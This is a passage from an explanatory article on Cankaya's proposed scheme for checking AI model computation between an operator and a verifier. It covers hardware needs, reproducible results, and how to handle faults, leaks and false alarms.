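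Cankaya thinks the checking area could be as small as three racks of servers, but his worked example is a request to a finished model, and training would be more demanding. The 14-terabyte checkpoint of a trillion-weight model would fill 175 chips with 80 GB of memory each, with no room left for the calculations, and each of the three clusters would need its own copy. The clusters must also get identical results, so they need the rounding information described above.

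The design protects the operator's secrets but creates some new disputes. A verifier's device could deliberately return a wrong result, which would block the answer and leak one bit of information, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate. An honest operator could also fail a check because of a cosmic ray or a software bug. The verifier couldn't treat every mismatch as cheating, because the agreement would soon collapse, or accept every excuse, because the checks would then deter nobody. Cankaya proposes testing the system for its usual false alarms before anyone relies on it, and agreeing in advance on steps of increasing disclosure that continue until both sides can tell a fault from a violation.
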